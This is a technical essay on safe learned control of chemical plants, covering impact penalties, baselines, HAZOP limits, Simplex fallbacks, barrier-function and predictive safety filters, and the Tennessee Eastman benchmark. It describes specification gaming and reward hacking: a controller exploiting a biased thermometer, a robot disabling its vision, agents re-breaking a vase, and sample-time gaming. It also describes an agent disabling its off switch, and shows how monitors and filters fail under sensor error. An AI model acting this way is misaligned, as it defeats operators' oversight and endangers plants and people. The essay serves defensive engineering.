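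The main proposals date from 2018 to 2020. Researchers tested them in gridworlds, small computer puzzles where an agent (the software that acts) moves from square to square. The puzzles are now outdated, but later methods still build on the proposals' formulas.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured change by what the agent can still do afterwards. Their reachability R(x; y) is 1 if the agent is already in state y, lower the more steps it needs to get there from x, and 0 if it can never get there. For a present state s and a baseline state s′, the penalty is

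d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where |S| is the number of possible states. The formula averages, over all states, how much harder each has become to reach. Cracking the tank's jacket would score badly, because many temperatures that the tank could previously hold would then be out of reach.

In one puzzle the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. A score of 0 meant the agent left the box in the corner, and 1 meant it took a safe detour. An agent without a penalty scored 0, and an agent with a relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. An agent with a cruder penalty, for making the baseline state unreachable, also scored 0. Both routes made that state unreachable and so received the same maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one.

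Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. If Q_i(s, a) is the most reward it could still earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, then

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" divides the penalty by Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅), so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter, then multiplies it by λ and subtracts it from the task reward. The auxiliary goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in the paper's tests. The paper's explanation is that breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with almost any goal, including the one the designer should have specified.

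The absolute value bars in the formula mean that gains in ability count as impact, as losses do. This matters for the off switch, because an agent that expects to be turned off in a moment can gain a great deal of ability by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The full method, which had a perfect model of each puzzle and looked nine steps ahead, passed all five puzzles, including the one with the switch. A version that learned without a model failed that one. When its λ was above 1, it also never reached the goal, because reaching the goal ended the run and with it every auxiliary goal, so success had a negative value of 1 − λ.

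In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, side effects matter because somebody may want the same surroundings for another job later. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for staying able to do such jobs:

extra reward = β D Σ_i F(i) V_i

F(i) is the probability that job i comes next. V_i is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the job would take and γ is a number slightly below 1, so quick jobs are worth more. β is the weight, and D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before it. The version with a baseline replaces N with the number of steps needed from the present state or from the baseline state, whichever is larger. The agent then earns nothing extra for keeping open an option that would have closed anyway. In a puzzle with two coins to collect and two boxes in the way, an ordinary agent caused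 two side effects per run, the exact method caused none, and a neural-network approximation averaged 0.53. With three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory.

Relative reachability is hard to apply to a plant because it compares states in pairs, and ten measurements with a hundred levels each give 10²⁰ possible states. Krakovna and colleagues said in 2018 that their exact measure was intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. Attainable utility preservation doesn't require these pairwise comparisons, but an agent using it must still learn what is attainable for every auxiliary goal.

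Apparently nobody has published a trial of any of these penalties on an industrial process. The work from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about software agents. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that raises λ after each bad outcome and lowers it after good ones. Overman and Bayati tested it on programming tasks and text games. A plant could use this method only if the bad outcomes it learned from were minor, such as alarms.

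*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on software agents that do one another favours, some of which harm an absent team. In cases set up as traps, the penalty cut the harmful share from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the rate of favours of all kinds fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Telling the agents exactly which edit had broken which test worked better, cutting the harmful share to 20.7% while the rate of favours rose to 87%. Software tests are very different from cooling systems, but the result is a reason to try the simple measure of giving the first tank's controller the second tank's temperature first.

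### A baseline for a tank that needs cooling

All these methods compare the plant with a baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can reward strange behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a puzzle where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with the reachability and utility penalties took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have counted as a change. A plant controller with that baseline would resist an operator who changed the product.

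The next candidate baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem but creates another. In a second puzzle, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation from the baseline. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

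Doing nothing is an even worse baseline for a reactor. If it means supplying no coolant, the reaction runs away and wrecks the tank. A measure that counts only losses relative to that baseline, such as relative reachability, then gives no penalty for any damage short of a wreck. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing crashes, so an agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty. A measure that counts change in either direction, such as attainable utility preservation, heavily penalizes the controller for preventing the accident if the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the runaway.

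Freezing the valve in its current position is a better definition of doing nothing, but only until the feed or the cooling water warms up, because a frozen valve can't respond. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) describes the same difficulty with a robot carrying a heavy box, for which suddenly stopping is far from passive. The paper suggests using a policy known to be safe but not especially good as the baseline.

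The tank's existing PID loop can serve as the baseline. Once a minute, the software can calculate what the loop would do with the coolant valve. It then uses a model of the plant to predict the next hour under the PID loop and under the learned controller's proposal, and penalizes the learned controller for the difference. This penalizes it for taking the second tank's water but not for ordinary cooling. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a similar idea from a blog post by Kosoy, in which the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human.

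The learned controller also isn't penalized for repeating the old controller's faults. If the PID loop already sends warm water into the river, the learned controller can do the same. Krakovna and colleagues accepted this in their 2020 paper, where the baseline represents what happens by default and isn't meant to be safe, but a plant owner should check the existing loop for harms before making it the baseline.

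The owner also has to decide how far back the comparison starts. In a puzzle from the same paper, an agent leaves a house to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind breaks a vase. A comparison that starts from the agent's latest action penalizes it for opening the door, but once the door is open, the broken vase counts as the default outcome and the agent has no reason to close the door. A plant controller might similarly open a bypass for start-up and leave it open. Comparing from the beginning of the run solves this in a puzzle of a few steps, but in a plant that runs for a year, the simulated PID plant would drift away from the real one long before the run ended. Restarting the comparison every shift is a possible compromise, though it would miss effects that take longer than a shift to develop.

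### From a HAZOP row to a limit

An impact penalty is meant to save the designer from listing harms, but a chemical plant usually has a HAZOP team that lists them anyway. Krakovna and colleagues agree that constraints work well when designers know exactly what to avoid. In 2020 they warned that without a general method, AI would stay in narrow domains where the designer can list everything it should not do. Although they saw this as a drawback, a plant owner could use the same condition to decide where to put a learned controller.

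To find deviations, a HAZOP team combines each quantity, such as flow, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For the shared cooling water, one row of the results might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Section | Cooling-water line to the second tank |
| Deviation | Less flow |
| Cause | Learned controller opens the first tank's valve too far |
| Consequence | Second tank warms towards 480 K |
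| Existing protection | Second tank's high-temperature trip |
| Action | Limit the first tank's share of the water |

The last entry still needs a number. Say the pump delivers 100 cubic metres an hour, the second tank needs 40 when its reaction is at its hottest, and the team keeps 10 in reserve for pump wear and meter error. The first tank may then take at most 100 − 40 − 10 = 50. If it needs at least 20 for its own safety, the constraint is

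20 ≤ F₁ ≤ 50 cubic metres an hour

where F₁ is the flow to the first tank. A cap on the valve opening would be simpler, but the same opening passes more water when the supply pressure rises, so the team limits the measured flow. A separate check on each proposed action can then enforce the limit while the plant runs.

Unlike an impact penalty, this limit has no weight λ, so the controller may not exceed 50 cubic metres however much electricity that would save. Krakovna and colleagues object that constraints are too rigid for general use, since an agent with a rule against irreversible changes could never break eggs to make an omelette. The HAZOP row avoids this problem because it forbids only one named harm.

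The same row also shows a hazard unrelated to AI. When the first tank trips, its protective system opens full cooling, which might take 80 of the 100 cubic metres and leave the second tank with half of what it needs. The team could set the trip to cut the second tank's feed too, or install a reserve cooling supply.

HAZOP teams usually look for the causes of deviations in broken equipment and human mistakes, but a learned controller can cause a deviation while every part of the plant works as designed. For each controller output, the team should therefore ask what happens if the controller moves that output to either end of its range, switches it between the ends as fast as it can, or does either with several outputs at once.

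### Fewer and smaller actions

An owner can shorten that list of questions by limiting the actions the system can take. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* does this with a simulated polymerisation reactor. Batch plants commonly follow a recipe. One step might be to run the feed pump at a certain rate and wait until the tank reaches a certain level. The learned system chooses the numbers in the recipe and the settings of the PID loops, but it can't skip the wait or add a step. The paper argues that because a batch needs only a few such choices, a policy that respects hard limits should be easier to find.

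Gu and colleagues used their best learned agent to find good values for two settings of the Industrial Benchmark, then fixed those values and left all the movement to a PID controller. Both settings ended up at the end of their permitted range. Optimisers often push settings to their limits, so engineers who approve a range need to test its corners, where every setting is at a limit, as well as its middle. The number of corners doubles with each added setting, from four with two settings to 1,024 with ten.

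A controller with few actions can still cause harmful side effects, though some engineers would say this is nearly impossible. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a button that cuts the power to a million homes, whose operator can only press it or not. The tank's coolant valve is also a single control, and it can cause a runaway. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, says side effects are "often impossible by definition" for simulated robots, but his reason is that their worlds contain only walls and objects that belong to the task, so there is nothing of value to break, however many actions the robots have.

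The claim holds up much better for sudden harms that the team knows about. If every permitted flow leaves the second tank enough water, no single decision by the controller can leave it short. But harms can also build up through steps that are each within the limits. A valve that may only move between 40% and 60% open can still move a hundred times an hour, or 876,000 times a year. If it lasts a million movements, it wears out in about 14 months at that rate, compared with almost 23 years at five movements an hour. Wear can also cause accidents, as metal fatigue did at Russia's Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in 2009.

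"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) mentions giving a system a limited budget of impact, which is easy to do for valve wear. The plant counts the valve's movements and allows, say, 120 a day. It has to keep the count outside the learned controller and preserve it through a restart.

Discharged heat is harder to limit. Fifty cubic metres of water an hour, warmed by 10 K, carries away about 580 kW, which some plants discharge into a river. The harm depends on how much water is in the river and how much heat other plants upstream have already added. Neither is shown on this plant's drawings, so a HAZOP that covers only the site will miss the problem. The limit on flow can make the harm worse, because the same heat in half the water warms it by 20 K instead of 10. The owner needs separate limits on the temperature and total heat of the discharge, and probably a reading from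 a river gauge.

A plant's instruments don't measure some side effects, such as corrosion inside a pipe. The plant can inspect the pipe before the learned controller starts and again some months later, and widen the controller's range only after a clean result. This is slow and may miss things, but it doesn't require a theory of what the controller might do.

### When a sensor stands in for the goal

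These limits and the reward all rely on measurements. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes and disables its own vision so that it won't find any. Lehman recalls a real case from early experiments in which Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on moving forward. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that moved forward by falling over.

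Even a simple controller can do this on the tank, because the thermometer is badly placed near the coolant inlet. Suppose the thermometer reads 8u degrees too low, where u is the valve opening from 0 to 1. The controller also sets the feed, and its reward depends on both production and keeping the reading at 475 K. During training it learns that opening the valve fully and adding more feed yields more product at the same reading. It then gets an excellent score while the thermometer shows 475 K and the middle of the tank is at 483 K.

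A limit of 480 K would not help if it used the same thermometer, and neither would an impact penalty calculated from that reading. The safety trip would still act, because it has its own thermometer in a better place. Comparing the two readings can also give the plant an earlier warning. If the gap between them was two degrees under the old controller and is now seven, somebody should find out why before the trip activates.

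It is better to keep at least one good measurement, such as the second thermometer, out of the reward. Including it would make the score reflect the tank more accurately, but training would start to favour conditions in which both thermometers read low, and the plant would have no independent check left. Similarly, if the plant samples the tank's product for laboratory tests at fixed hours and the results feed the reward, a controller can learn to make good product only at those hours. Taking the samples at random times prevents this.

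Agents can also game impact penalties. The agent that put the rescued vase back on the belt did this by causing the damage, which lowered the measured impact.

### Which side effects an engineer can specify

A narrow controller can avoid a side effect without understanding it, but people must know the effect exists, the plant must measure it or something closely tied to it, and someone must set a limit. Starving the second tank, wearing out the valve and overheating the discharge all meet these conditions. Setting the discharge limit requires information from outside the site, and probably a biologist, but a conventional program can enforce it.

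Corrosion is a borderline case, because people know about it but the controller receives no signal of it. An owner can specify inspections and a cautious operating range, but cannot specify a limit that responds to corrosion within the hour.

These methods cannot reliably prevent two kinds of side effect. The first is an interaction that nobody on the team has thought of, such as a link through a forgotten drain. An impact penalty with the PID loop as its baseline might catch some of these, but only if the drain affects a measured variable and the plant model predicts that effect. The second arises when the limits conflict and someone has to choose between harms. If the pump fails and delivers only 50 cubic metres an hour while each tank needs 40, no setting respects both limits. For a few foreseeable conflicts, the team should decide in advance which reaction to stop first. For the rest,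 the plant needs a person with the authority to shut things down, and a controller that leaves that person enough time to do so.

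## Theory of robustness: safety filters, fallback control and their assumptions

A limit such as 50 cubic metres of cooling water an hour protects the second tank only if it still holds when something in the plant goes wrong. Different problems call for different defences. A storage tank with an inlet valve, a drain and a level sensor is enough to show how the problems differ.

A disturbance comes from outside, as when an upstream pump suddenly delivers more liquid. Engineers can often estimate how large it could get and leave a margin of that size. A fault means that a part has stopped doing its job, as when the level sensor freezes at its last reading or the inlet valve sticks open. Equipment can also drift. Sludge may narrow the drain over several months, too slowly for anyone to notice from day to day, until a model that used to be accurate is wrong. Distribution shift can happen even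 when every part works perfectly, for example if the owner starts storing a lighter liquid that never appeared in the training data. An attacker may also falsify the level reading and can wait for the worst possible moment to do it, when random errors seldom occur.

In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) tested learned controllers against false data and attacks that block communication. The learned part adjusted the settings of a PID or model predictive controller. The most resilient controllers were trained with a reward for steadily reducing a combination of present and accumulated error. One of the scores is odd because it is one minus the ratio of the error after the attack to the error before it, so a controller that recovers exactly its old accuracy scores zero. These results are for particular attacks,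 whereas the methods in the rest of this section aim to guarantee that a limit holds.

### Limits on average and at every step

Bloor and colleagues warn about limits that hold only on average, and they also distinguish safety during training from safety in the finished controller. Process plants typically need limits to hold at every step in both phases, but standard constrained reinforcement learning mostly deals with the finished controller.

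Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that also satisfies

E[Σ c] ≤ d

For the storage tank, c could be 1 for every minute in which the tank overflows and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of overflow minutes the owner will accept per run. A common training method subtracts λ(Σc − d) from the reward, raising λ while Σc is above d and lowering it while Σc is below d. Engineers therefore choose d, which has a plain meaning, and the software adjusts λ.

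If training converges and the plant behaves like the training environment, the average stays within the budget. Suppose a run lasts a day and d is 0.01. The budget then allows the tank to overflow for one minute every hundred days, or for an hour about every 16 years. The two count equally in the formula, although the hour-long overflow might be worse for people living nearby.

A stricter version limits the probability of a violation at each step. But a 99.9% chance of staying within the limit in any given minute still allows more than one minute of violation a day on average, because a day has 1,440 minutes. Bloor and colleagues describe methods that meet such conditions by keeping the policy some distance inside the limit, with more distance where the model's predictions are less certain.

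Setting the budget d to zero would forbid every violation, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) treats this as a limiting case of the same mathematics. But in ordinary training a controller learns about overflows by causing them, so a zero budget does not protect a real tank during that period. Nor can any finite number of test runs without an overflow prove that the probability of one is zero. Engineers who need the limit to hold at every step usually put a separate check between the learned controller and the valve.

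### An untrusted controller and a trusted fallback

The Simplex architecture is an early check of this kind, and its inventors had factories in mind. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that never adopted a better process its own researchers had developed. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to change the code had stopped production. Sha and his colleagues wanted Simplex to let engineers try new software on a running plant even if the software contained errors.

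The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and let them vote. Every copy has the same design errors, so voting doesn't catch them. Voting also complicates upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two upgraded computers outvote the old one. Shared design errors are still a problem. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital controls in nuclear plants suggests that several channels fail together mainly because identical copies share software faults, and the established defence is to use different designs.

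Simplex uses a complex controller, which may be a neural network, a fallback controller and a monitor. At each step, the complex controller proposes a command and the monitor predicts the state of the plant after that command. If the fallback controller could still recover the plant from that state, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The fallback can perform much worse than the complex controller because it only has to keep the plant safe. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Google's data-centre cooling also relies on separate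 checks, with two layers for each setpoint.

The plant never leaves the region from which the fallback can recover it, provided that region is worked out correctly. Sha and colleagues also assume that the plant's state can be observed and controlled. Sha's later paper adds that faults in the complex software must not corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that both must run on time, and that the fallback must work despite every fault the engineers planned for.

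Timing alone can move the boundary substantially. Suppose the storage tank has a floor area of 2 m², a rim at 4 m and a drain that removes 0.05 m³/min, and liquid is flowing in at 0.60 m³/min. The fallback takes two minutes to close the inlet valve, during which about 0.5 m³ collects and raises the level by 0.25 m. If the monitor checks once a minute, the level can rise by another 0.275 m before the next check. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 3.47 m, more than half a metre below the rim.

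The reactor tank is a harder case because its fallback would be the old PID loop, which may be unable to recover the tank at 479 K if the stirrer has lost its blades. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system.

The same division of labour suits language models that advise operators. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a test for such advice, the model proposes an action and an independent program checks whether it is admissible. This design uses the structure of Simplex without its formal guarantee, as the paper acknowledges.

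### A barrier below the rim

Simplex replaces the learned controller when it brings the plant too close to an unsafe state. A safety filter can instead correct a single command and leave the learned controller running. One common design uses a control barrier function h, which is positive while the plant is safe and reaches zero at the safety limit.

Take the same storage tank, now with a valve that responds at once, and let

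h = 4 − level

The level is 3.6 m, so h is 0.4 m. The filter requires h to be at least half its present value, or 0.2 m, after the next one-minute step. The level may therefore rise by 0.2 m, which over an area of 2 m² is 0.40 m³ of liquid. The drain removes 0.05 m³ in that minute, so the highest permitted inflow is 0.45 m³/min. If the learned controller proposes 0.60 m³/min, the filter cuts it to 0.45, but if the proposal is 0.30, the filter leaves it unchanged.

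A controller that keeps asking for 0.60 gets less every minute:

| Minute | Level at start (m) | Permitted inflow (m³/min) | Level at end (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.45 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 0.25 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 3.90 | 0.15 | 3.95 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 0.10 | 3.975 |

The level gets closer and closer to 4 m without reaching it. Without the filter, the tank would overflow after about 87 seconds.

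Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the general condition, in which f(x, u) is the state that the model predicts after action u in state x:

h(f(x, u)) − h(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α sets how quickly the plant may use up its remaining margin, and α(h) = h/2 gives the rule for the tank. If the plant starts safe and some available action always satisfies the condition, h never becomes negative. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one proposed.

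Whether such an action always exists depends on the equipment. In the storage tank it does, because the valve can shut completely. For the reactor, h = 480 − T, where T is the temperature in kelvin, would be a bad barrier function. At 479 K the temperature is within the limit, but if the reaction already gives off more heat than full cooling can remove, the reactor will pass 480 K whatever the filter does. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the main challenge as finding a valid barrier function for a plant with limited actuators, which is much harder than using one.

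### The same filter with a bad sensor

Now suppose the level sensor reads 0.3 m low, showing 3.6 m when the true level is 3.9 m. The filter again permits 0.45 m³/min. A net 0.40 m³ enters in the next minute, but the tank has room for only 0.20 m³. It overflows after 30 seconds and spills 200 litres by the end of the minute.

The tank then keeps overflowing. The true level stays at the rim while the sensor still reads 3.7 m, so the filter calculates that 0.3 m of margin remains and permits an inflow of 0.35 m³/min indefinitely. The drain removes 0.05 m³/min and the other 0.30 m³/min spills over the rim. At the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri, sensors that read too low contributed to an overflow in 2005.

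A sensor can make this error without being broken. Many level sensors measure the pressure at the bottom of the tank and calculate the level by assuming a certain density. If the owner switches from water to a liquid that is 8% less dense, a sensor calibrated for water will read about 0.3 m low when the level is 3.9 m. A second sensor of the same type would have the same error, but a float switch near the rim would not, because it doesn't calculate the level from pressure.

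The model can also be wrong. If the drain blocks while the filter's model still includes an outflow of 0.05 m³/min, a controller that always uses the highest permitted inflow overflows the tank in the fourth minute. If the inlet valve sticks at 0.60, the filter's command has no effect.

The filter needs no general intelligence, because it does only one subtraction and a little other arithmetic, which an ordinary plant controller could handle. The learned controller doesn't have to be intelligent or even competent either, because the guarantee covers any command it might send. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the tank model and the level measurement, and on the fallback, which here means the ability to shut the valve.

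Designers can allow for errors whose maximum size they know. If the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.3 m, the filter can add 0.3 m to every reading. At a reading of 3.6 m it then permits only 0.15 m³/min, and the tank doesn't overflow. When the sensor is right, this margin leaves 0.6 m³ of storage unusable, or 7.5% of the tank. The same margin covers a falsified reading that is off by no more than 0.3 m. An attacker has no reason to stay within that limit, so the float switch should have its own wiring to the valve.

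### Planning a way back

A predictive safety filter plans further ahead than a barrier function, which looks only one step ahead. Suppose the learned controller on the reactor proposes cutting the coolant for a minute. Starting from the measured state, the filter searches for a sequence of coolant flows over, say, the next 20 minutes that begins with the proposed cut. Each predicted state must respect the limits, and the last must lie in a small region, perhaps around 460 K, where engineers already know that a simple controller can hold the tank. If such a sequence exists, the filter allows the cut. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the cut for which one exists. It repeats the calculation a minute later.

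The tank stays safe because the filter always has an earlier plan to fall back on. If the next search finds nothing better, the filter can follow the remaining 19 minutes of that plan and then hand over to the simple controller. For this to work, Schoellig and colleagues state that the plant must be able to stay in the final region indefinitely and the model must be right. Robust versions tighten the limits along the plan to allow for a bounded model error.

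This method avoids describing every safe state in advance, but the computer must finish the search in time. For a plant with linear equations and limits, the search is a standard problem that software solves reliably. The reactor's equations are nonlinear, so the search is harder, and a solver may run late or miss a plan that exists. The designer has to specify what the controller does in either case, and continuing the old plan is the natural choice.

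A strong disturbance can also push the plant to a state from which no plan respects every limit. The filter must still send a command, so designers often let it violate limits but penalize violations heavily. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough penalty proportional to the violation makes the filter violate limits only when no plan can respect them all. The penalties on runaway described earlier did not guarantee this, because a reward could outweigh them.

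Shielding began in reinforcement learning. The original kind of shield divides the plant into finitely many states and works out in advance which actions in each state could ever lead to an accident. It then blocks those actions during training and use. The guarantee holds only if the simplified states cover everything the plant can do. A coarse division also makes the shield stricter. If one state covers every level from 3.5 to 4 m, the shield has to treat 3.6 m like 4 m and limit inflow to the 0.05 m³/min that the drain removes. The barrier function permitted 0.45 m³/min at 3.6 m.

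Newer shields look ahead as predictive filters do, but they don't search for a recovery plan. They simulate the proposed action followed by a fixed backup policy, such as shutting the inlet valve. If the simulated plant stays safe, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it runs the backup. This is faster than searching and easier to check, but it rejects any action that would be safe only with a better recovery than the backup. The simulation must be accurate, and the backup must work on the real plant as it does in the simulation.

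### Learning without accidents

All of these filters can run while a controller is still learning, so they are one approach to safe exploration. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to reach a goal or circle a track without hitting walls or pillars. The car had no violations in five training runs on each task when a filter simulated each action followed by a fallback. It had some when the filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, but fewer than with two methods that used no filter.

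A car is safe once it stops, so the better filter could use any plan that ended with the car standing still. A chemical plant may lack this advantage because an exothermic reaction doesn't stop on command.

If the controller trains in a simulator instead, the simulator should include the faults and drift that engineers expect, such as a sensor that reads low or a drain at half capacity. The controller will still learn only about conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

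Software can learn from real, recorded plant data without disturbing the plant, but the data cover only what the old controller did. If operators never let more than 0.50 m³/min into the tank above 3.5 m, the data contain no evidence about the effect of 0.60 m³/min at that level, and the software has to extrapolate. Some of its estimates will be too optimistic, and training then favours the actions it overrates. Bloor and colleagues describe a remedy, conservative Q-learning, which deliberately makes the estimates more pessimistic for actions that are rare or absent in the data. This keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour but does not guarantee that it will respect any limit.

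Checking the resulting policy against old data is also difficult. The usual method weights each recorded run by how likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions. But most industrial controllers always choose the same action in the same state. Where the new policy would have chosen differently, the weight is zero and the record provides no information.

Operators can also let the controller learn on the real equipment within narrow limits. They might start by keeping inflows within 5% of the old controller's choice and widen the range after each month without trouble, so that the new data cover slightly more conditions than the old. However, when a plant's operation hardly varies, the data contain little information about how it responds to changes, a problem known in adaptive control for decades. Operators may have to schedule small deliberate changes for times when staff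 are watching.

### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

A controller that could recognise unfamiliar conditions could hand control to a fallback before its errors mattered. The simplest test checks whether each measurement lies within the range of the training data, but it misses unusual combinations. A coolant valve 80% open and a rising temperature may each be common, but together they suggest that the stirrer has lost its blades.

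Comparing predictions with results catches more. If the model predicted that the reactor would cool by two degrees and it cooled by half a degree, something has changed, even if nobody knows what. But this test can miss a constant sensor error. If the storage tank's level sensor always reads 0.3 m low, it still measures a rise of 0.2 m correctly, so predictions and results agree until the tank overflows.

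Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, describe a filter that checks its own predictions against what happens. It predicts how safe a proposed action is, with a range around the prediction. It adjusts the range when its predictions turn out badly, and switches to a safer policy when the range suggests danger. In the long run, the share of wrong ranges stays below a limit that the designer sets. They call this a soft guarantee, and it would be very weak in a plant. With a 5% limit, a filter that runs once a minute could be wrong 72 times a day. Most of those errors would be harmless, but the guarantee doesn't separate them from the dangerous ones. It also provides little assurance in the first hours after a sudden change, when the filter has few errors to learn from.

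Detection is therefore more useful for drift than for a sudden fault. It also requires a fallback to switch to. If the stirrer has lost its blades, a fallback PID loop is operating outside the conditions engineers tuned it for too, so the right response may be to stop the feed and call someone.

### The objection that filters are too cautious

Many engineers expect a filter to reduce performance, but in the storage tank example, part of the reduction came from the designer's choice to be cautious. At 3.6 m, the filter cut the inflow to 0.45 m³/min because the designer required half the margin to remain. An inflow of 0.85 m³/min would only just have filled the tank to 4 m by the end of the minute, and the valve could then have shut.

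Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that steps in only when an action would take the plant out of the largest region in which it can be kept safe. They prove that a controller that trains and later runs with such a filter can, in the long run, achieve as much reward as the best policy that never breaks a limit. The limits themselves can still cost money, as noted earlier, but a perfect filter needn't add to that loss.

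The theorem assumes a perfect filter and a plant that doesn't change over time, but neither assumption holds in practice. According to Oh and colleagues, calculating the largest safe region exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables. A distillation column can have hundreds, so researchers train networks to approximate the region. *FAITH* (2026), which uses a learned filter, states that its version of the theorem provides no guarantee for the controller that actually runs.

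How cautious a safety filter is depends on its design. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared filters that assess safety from a compressed description of a camera image. A simulated planner had 60 actions to reach a goal without touching anything. Two of the filters blocked so many safe actions that the planner missed most of its goals. A third, which used a description trained separately for safety, prevented most of the contacts, and the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. However, the planner touched walls more often with this filter than with the others, and the test used only one environment.

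In Simplex, the untrusted controller can operate only where the fallback can still recover the system. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, gave a mobile robot several fallback controllers to choose from, which widened the range in which the untrusted controller could operate. Choosing took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A reactor could similarly have one fallback for normal feed and another for reduced feed, though engineers would have to verify both.

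A filter can also fail by doing too little. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a filter based on a learned model kept a simulated drone at a safe height but never enforced the speed limit on two simulated walking and running robots. The paper attributes this to a large allowance for model error that left the filter inactive. An owner who only counts interventions might mistake an inactive filter for one that is performing well. Sending the filter deliberately bad commands, in simulation or with the plant in a safe condition, would expose the problem.

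### Plants without accurate models

A safety filter can use a much cruder model than a controller. This partly answers the other common objection, that if a plant has a model good enough for a filter, model predictive control could run it and a learned controller would hardly be needed. Running the storage tank well might require a forecast of the next day's demand, but the filter needs only the tank's floor area and a pessimistic estimate of the drain's flow. Setting that estimate to zero lowers the permitted inflow from 0.45 to 0.40 m³/min, and a blocked drain then no longer causes an overflow.

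This works only when engineers know which numbers are uncertain and whether the cautious choice is a higher or lower value. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about quantities in a known set of equations from uncertainty about the equations themselves. Using a cautious figure for the drain addresses the first kind, but it doesn't protect against a second inlet pipe that the equations leave out.

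In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to build a safety filter without a model of the plant. They keep the mathematical form of a predictive filter but use reinforcement learning to find the parameters that would normally come from the plant's equations. In their numerical tests, the learned filter was safer than both a conventional predictive filter and an ordinary neural network, and it intervened less. However, their safety certificate applies to plants with linear equations, and checking it requires those equations. It also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem completely, but the fast version stops after a few iterations. The filter learns from penalties for violations, so training it for a hazardous plant would require a simulator, which is itself a model of the plant.

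The reactor would be a hard case for any of these methods. A filter's model must be most accurate just below 480 K, where the plant has the least data because operators have always avoided those temperatures. An owner could set the filter's limit at the highest temperature with good records, perhaps 476 K, and rely on the trip for the last four degrees. The trip needs no model because it only compares the measured temperature with a set value.

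## Experiments in simulated plants

An engineer can check the storage tank's safety filter by hand, but most plants have far too many variables for that. One of the most widely used simulated chemical plants has 50 variables, well past the point where it is practical to calculate the largest safe region exactly. For plants of this size, researchers usually run the learned controller in simulation and count how often it fails.

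### The Tennessee Eastman process

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated plant that Downs and Vogel derived from a real industrial process and published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a vapour-liquid separator, a compressor that recycles unreacted gas, and a stripper that purifies the liquid product. A controller reads 41 measurements and can adjust 12 inputs, including valves.

The plant is unstable, so without control it drifts away from its operating point until it trips. It trips if the reactor's pressure exceeds 3,000 kPa, if the reactor's temperature exceeds 175 °C, or if one of three vessels holds too much or too little liquid. The stripper, for example, must hold between 1 and 8 cubic metres. A revised version of the simulation has 28 disturbances that an experimenter can switch on, such as a change in feed composition or the loss of one feed.

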